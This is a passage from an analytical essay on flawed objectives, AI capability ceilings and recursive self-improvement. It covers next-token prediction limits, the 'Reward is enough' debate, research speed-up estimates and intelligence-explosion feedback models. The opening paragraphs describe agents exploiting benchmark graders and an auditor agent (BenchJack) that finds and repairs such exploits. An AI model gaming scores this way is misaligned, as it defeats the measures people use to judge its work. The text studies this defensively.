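The general objection to all these remedies is that designers can protect a score only against failures they can imagine or measure, and a more capable optimiser will find others. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large enough space of possible plans is bound to contain some that work against the people doing the search. Such plans may not appear until optimisation is strong, so a score that survives testing with today's agents might fail with the next ones. In a small example from the Berkeley audits, the team's agent reached 73 per cent on OSWorld in April, and its auditor scored above 90 per cent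 a month later.

Competition makes the problem worse, because customers and investors can see a company's scores but usually can't see the risk. A company that uses a quantiliser with *q* at 1 per cent gives up some of its score for safety. If scores are normally distributed, a rival that uses 0.1 per cent scores about 0.7 standard deviations higher. The rival also accepts a limit on expected harm that is ten times as high.

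People can also use better optimisers to improve their measures. Wang and colleagues paired BenchJack with a second agent that repaired each benchmark after every successful attack. On the four better-designed benchmarks, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from near 100 per cent to under 10 per cent. On OSWorld and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, it fell to zero within three rounds. OpenAI likewise says that faults in its coding tests have recently become easier to find, because models can now inspect the tests and the attempts in detail.

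The repairs worked much less well on some other benchmarks. A single round stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones on SWE-bench Verified and several others. Those benchmarks had basic design faults, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which small repairs couldn't remove. A rate of zero means only that this auditor, running on Claude Code, found no more exploits, and a stronger auditor might find some.

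The reply is most convincing where people can prove that a score is wrong. If an agent gets 100 per cent without attempting a task, the scoring is faulty, so an auditor can search for such cases automatically and confirm each one. Nobody can do this for scores that rate research ideas or alignment arguments, because there is no quick way to show that a highly rated one is bad. An automated auditor would need to be able to judge the ideas and arguments itself, which is what the scores were meant to do.

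## Judging what sets the ceiling on the AI's capability

The harm a flawed objective can do depends partly on how capable the AI pursuing it becomes. A narrow objective might keep an AI's abilities narrow, or an AI that learns from people might be unable to surpass them. Language models are a good test of both ideas because they first learn to predict the next token of text that people wrote.

### Predicting what people write

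Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that this objective doesn't limit a model to human skill, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list chose the primes and then multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, and it can predict the primes confidently only if it can factor the product. If the first prime has ten digits, a model that guesses blindly loses about 3.3 bits on each digit, or roughly 30 bits in all. A model that can factor loses only about one bit, because it doesn't know which of the two primes comes first.

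Ordinary text contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Mistakes also take skill to predict, since the model has to work out how a particular person will go wrong. In all these cases, a model could lower its loss further by becoming more capable than the writer.

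The loss does have a floor. If *p* is the true probability of each possible next token and *q* is the model's estimate, then

average loss = H(*p*) + KL

Here H(*p*) is the entropy of the text, −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*), and KL is the divergence between *p* and *q*. Training can reduce only the KL term. On a record of fair coin tosses, even the best predictor loses an average of one bit per toss. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that knows someone well enough to give a 20 per cent chance to the nonsense word they are about to invent. That mind would still lose log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, when the word came.

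Real models have a loss well above the lowest possible. One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied that the lowest possible loss is little guide to what a particular system can achieve, which depends more on its design and its limits. A model has a limited number of weights and does a limited number of steps per token, too few to factor a large number. Rare skills also have little effect on the loss. If lists of primes made up one byte in a billion of the training text, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about three billionths of a bit per byte. And training works by small improvements, so it may never produce a skill that is useless until nearly complete.

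Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than being a human. Another reader objected that intelligence beyond the human level would also help with being a human, because cleverer people are better at getting what they want. This objection doesn't refute the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to do the training task perfectly. A third reader pointed out that human ability isn't enough to play chess or calculate the digits of pi perfectly either.

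A model that predicts text better than people do may still write no better than they do, because the best continuation of a weak student's essay contains the student's mistakes. The objective may limit what a model shows more than what it can do, and later training can bring out abilities it doesn't show. Companies now also train models with reinforcement learning and on text written by other models, so whether prediction alone has a ceiling matters less than it did in 2023. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that stressing next-token prediction confuses levels, since people are predictors of their next sensations in the same sense.

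### One reward or several

More generally, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough" that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. A squirrel that maximises its survival time, for example, has to perceive, learn and remember, though nobody rewards it for any of these separately. On this view, a simple reward can produce wide abilities if the environment demands them. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, introduces the hypothesis cautiously, saying that maximising reward *may* be enough to understand intelligence.

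The paper's boldest suggestion is that reward maximisation could lead to artificial general intelligence. In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept the hypothesis for knowledge, learning and imitation, and agree that a single reward can give rise to simple language. They object to the reward being scalar, meaning one number. Most agents outside board games have several conflicting aims, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that social intelligence, the subtler uses of language and adapting to new tasks all depend on keeping those aims separate.

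Part of their argument repeats the problem with the training recipes, where no constant price per hour could select recipe D. They add that a single number can't represent a strict order of priorities, in which no gain on the second aim makes up for any loss on the first. A very large penalty for losses on the first aim comes close, but only if the possible gains on the second are limited.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals is more closely related to capability. They conclude that an agent with a single reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes significantly. In the recipe example, raising the penalty for each hour from 0.005 to 0.01 bits per byte changed the best recipe from B to A. An agent that had recorded loss and time separately could switch at once, but one that had kept only each recipe's total under the old penalty would have to run the recipes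 again.

Language models weaken that conclusion. Developers train them with losses and rewards that are single numbers, yet they can pursue a new goal given one sentence of instructions. The biological evidence is also mixed. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company, which work over different lengths of time, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that no single reward could combine them. But they also describe evolution as optimising only reproductive fitness. If so, a single objective produced highly intelligent creatures with many aims, though only after an enormous search. Their objections give good reasons to design agents with several rewards, partly for safety, but don't show that a single reward puts a low ceiling on skill.

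### What an AI would have to improve

If a narrow objective doesn't cap ability, an AI with a measurable research task might improve itself, then use its greater ability to improve itself again. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists five parts of a system that learning could change: weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. Autoresearch changes the architecture and the training code but not the data or the score, while AIDE² rewrites the code around an unchanged language model.

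Full recursive self-improvement would change all five, and Weston and Foerster say it is still theoretical. Changing the objective poses a particular problem because a model that grades its own work can produce unlimited feedback, but somebody has to establish that its grades are reliable. Weston and Foerster recommend building AI that does research with people, which they expect to be faster and safer than removing people. Theirs is a position paper and includes no experiment comparing the two approaches.

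Even a system that could change everything about itself might not improve for long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that positive feedback doesn't imply runaway growth, because computing power, data, energy, human decisions and diminishing returns may limit it. How soon these limits matter depends on the task.

### When the score stops helping

An AI can reach the top of a test's scale while its ability still has room to grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits to near the maximum on SWE-bench in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, they went from about 20 per cent to near the maximum in fifteen months. An agent that scores close to 100 per cent has almost nothing left to learn from the test, and people can't use the test to see whether the next model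 is better. They can write a harder one, so this ceiling is usually a limit of the test rather than of the AI.

Other ceilings come from the task itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a kernel that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity. No researcher, however intelligent, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Language model training has had much more room for improvement. They report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between the model's release in 2019 and 2026.

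Noise can stop a search well before it reaches such a limit. Suppose, as before, that repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte. For a true gain of *δ* to stand two standard errors clear of zero, a team needs about

8 × (0.002/*δ*)²

runs of the new recipe and as many of the old one. A gain of 0.001 takes 32 runs of each, and a gain of 0.0001 takes 3,200. At autoresearch's 12 runs an hour, 3,200 runs occupy one GPU for 11 days. As an agent uses up the large improvements, each test of a smaller one therefore becomes much more expensive. A cleverer agent can reduce the noise, for instance by comparing recipes on the same data in the same order, but it can't avoid the need to repeat experiments.

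### The price of experiments

Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of GPUs, most of the researchers will be waiting for results. No one knows how far better thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to estimate this, and it was inconclusive.

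Small experiments can help only if their results carry over to large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that improvements in algorithms have been worth about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. To show what this could mean, they use an extreme model:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* = 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more unless *T* also increases. The same evidence has a less restrictive explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build such models, and they might find others if their computing power stopped growing.

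Research also tends to become harder over time, since people find the easiest improvements first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. AI seems to follow the same pattern. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while the research effort behind them also tripled.

### The steps nobody can score

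A research agent may speed up the measurable part of a project enormously and still leave the project slow. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a 100-day project has 60 days of work with a clear score and 40 days of choosing the question, judging surprising results and deciding what to believe. If the scorable work becomes 50 times faster, it takes 1.2 days and the whole project takes 41.2, which is about 2.4 times faster. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of work that is scorable.

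| Share of work that can be scored | Speed-up if that work is 50 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

Once the scorable part is fast, even a small improvement in the rest matters more than speeding up the scorable part further. If AI also halved the 40 days of judgement, the 100-day project would take 21.2 days, a speed-up of 4.7 times. Making the scorable part instantaneous while judgement still took 40 days would give a speed-up of only 2.5 times.

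Anthropic argues that the unscored share is small, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend their time on the few per cent of the work that sets direction, each can steer many more projects. The formula also assumes the division of labour stays the same. A team whose experiments take minutes instead of weeks could test ten ideas rather than debate which is best. That works for ideas with a quick test, but much less well for research directions and alignment arguments that take years to judge.

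Models may also become able to do the unscored part, although Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled it badly. Anthropic collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These figures are useful for comparing the models with each other but not with people, because Anthropic, as it acknowledges, chose moments when the researcher had done poorly.

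### Systems that no one can predict far ahead

Some ceilings would remain even with unlimited researchers and a perfect score. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. A small error in measuring the starting point grows roughly as

error after time *t* = initial error × e^(λ*t*)

where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. Suppose the error doubles every day. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately then extends a useful forecast by only ten days, and a million times more accurately by 20. Greater intelligence can help an AI to use its measurements fully, but it can't recover information that the measurements don't contain.

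This ceiling restricts some goals much more than others. Two training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights but almost the same loss, so an agent that wants a low loss doesn't need to predict the weights. Forecasters can predict a region's average temperature in July without knowing the weather on any one day. An AI may also steer a system it can't predict by measuring often and making small corrections. The ceiling most restricts plans that depend on one exact outcome far in the future and leave no chance to correct course.

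A model could reach all of these ceilings and still be far better than people at most research, so their practical importance depends on how close current systems are to them.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic reports the results of a test it repeats for every new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The company says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

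This is good evidence that AI can far exceed that human benchmark when the goal and the score are fixed. It is weaker evidence about research as a whole. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, and companies have probably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code they use for their largest models. The benchmark of four to eight hours of work also doesn't show the most that skilled people can achieve.

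Broader measures show smaller gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

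Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 supports a more cautious view. It reports that the model isn't close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it doesn't cross the threshold the company's safety policy sets for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". This too is the company's own assessment.

The two sets of findings are compatible. An agent can speed up one well-defined task 52-fold while people still choose the tasks, wait for large training runs and check the results. But neither set shows whether the gains will lead to further gains.

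### When progress feeds on itself

A feedback loop accelerates if research effort grows faster than the amount of research each further improvement requires. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If the previous doubling gave the company twice as much research effort, for example by letting it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, the next doubling takes equally long and progress is steady. If research effort tripled, the next doubling would take two thirds of the time, and progress would accelerate. If it rose by only 50%, the next doubling would take a third longer.

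*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a general version of this comparison, in which progress becomes self-amplifying when feedback is strong relative to how quickly research gets harder. The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether this has happened. A company with more productive researchers would advance faster even without feedback, and progress may still look slow when it first becomes self-amplifying. Rising difficulty can later end the self-amplification. If companies share their improvements, progress can become self-amplifying across the field even when it doesn't within any single company.

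*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, asks whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster once AI systems can do all AI research, with computer hardware held fixed. The key parameter is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought concludes that the ratio is probably above 1, and that the first systems to fully automate AI research might then create dramatically better ones within months.

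The margin is thin. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the ratio is ln 4/ln 3, or about 1.26. But the six-month figure is a compromise between two estimates, and the one for training language models was eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. At eight months, the ratio falls to about 0.95, which is below 1 and reverses the conclusion.

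Forethought also examines two obstacles, the shortage of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. It argues that better algorithms have already made both experiments and training more efficient, so both could keep getting faster as the software improved. This is plausible for experiments on small models, but weaker if new algorithms show their value only at the largest scale the fixed hardware allows.

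### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough, while people still do much of the work. Progress in their model is self-sustaining if it would go on accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. That happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software efficiency

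They set the return to research at 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The slope of the index against computing power gives 6.5 for the last quantity, so tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. The middle quantity must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

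They estimate that each point raises productivity by 9 per cent. They start from Cunningham and colleagues' observation that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's employees estimated, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to raise productivity about tenfold. At 9 per cent a point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by roughly half, so each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before if staff and hardware stayed the same.

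The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's output rather than the whole research effort, which also depends on computing power. METR's range of 1.4 to 2 would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over a period when the gains were growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the earlier ones, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

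The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. One study they cite found that software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year. If research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate. The conclusion would reverse once efficiency improved about sevenfold a year. But research effort may also have grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and counting that growth would raise the threshold again.

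The calculation also leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. In an extended version of the model, these economic loops add to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone were too weak. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the version without the economic loops, mainly for simplicity and because they expect those loops to be slower. The extended version also needs five more quantities, and there is little direct evidence for some of them, such as how much a gain in capability raises economic output. Investment can also run into obstacles. In the United States, opponents stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

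### A fast loop with a narrow result

The objective could still limit the AI by determining which of its abilities accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. An AI that became steadily better at lowering losses and speeding up kernels could therefore drive rapid progress in AI research benchmarks, mathematics and programming, while its ability to run a business or judge a social policy improved much more slowly.

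Even the narrow loop may come in spurts. Suppose training needs two processes, and AI can improve only the second. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency *A* satisfies

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

When both processes have an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency to about 0.91, but making it a thousand times as efficient raises it only to 0.999. Progress then stalls until AI or someone else finds a way to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking takes few resources, such as in running models more efficiently, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as in designing new architectures.

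Narrow and broad abilities might not stay separate. A system that searched only for a better benchmark score could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to update its own weights while in use. Either method would also help with tasks that have no benchmark.
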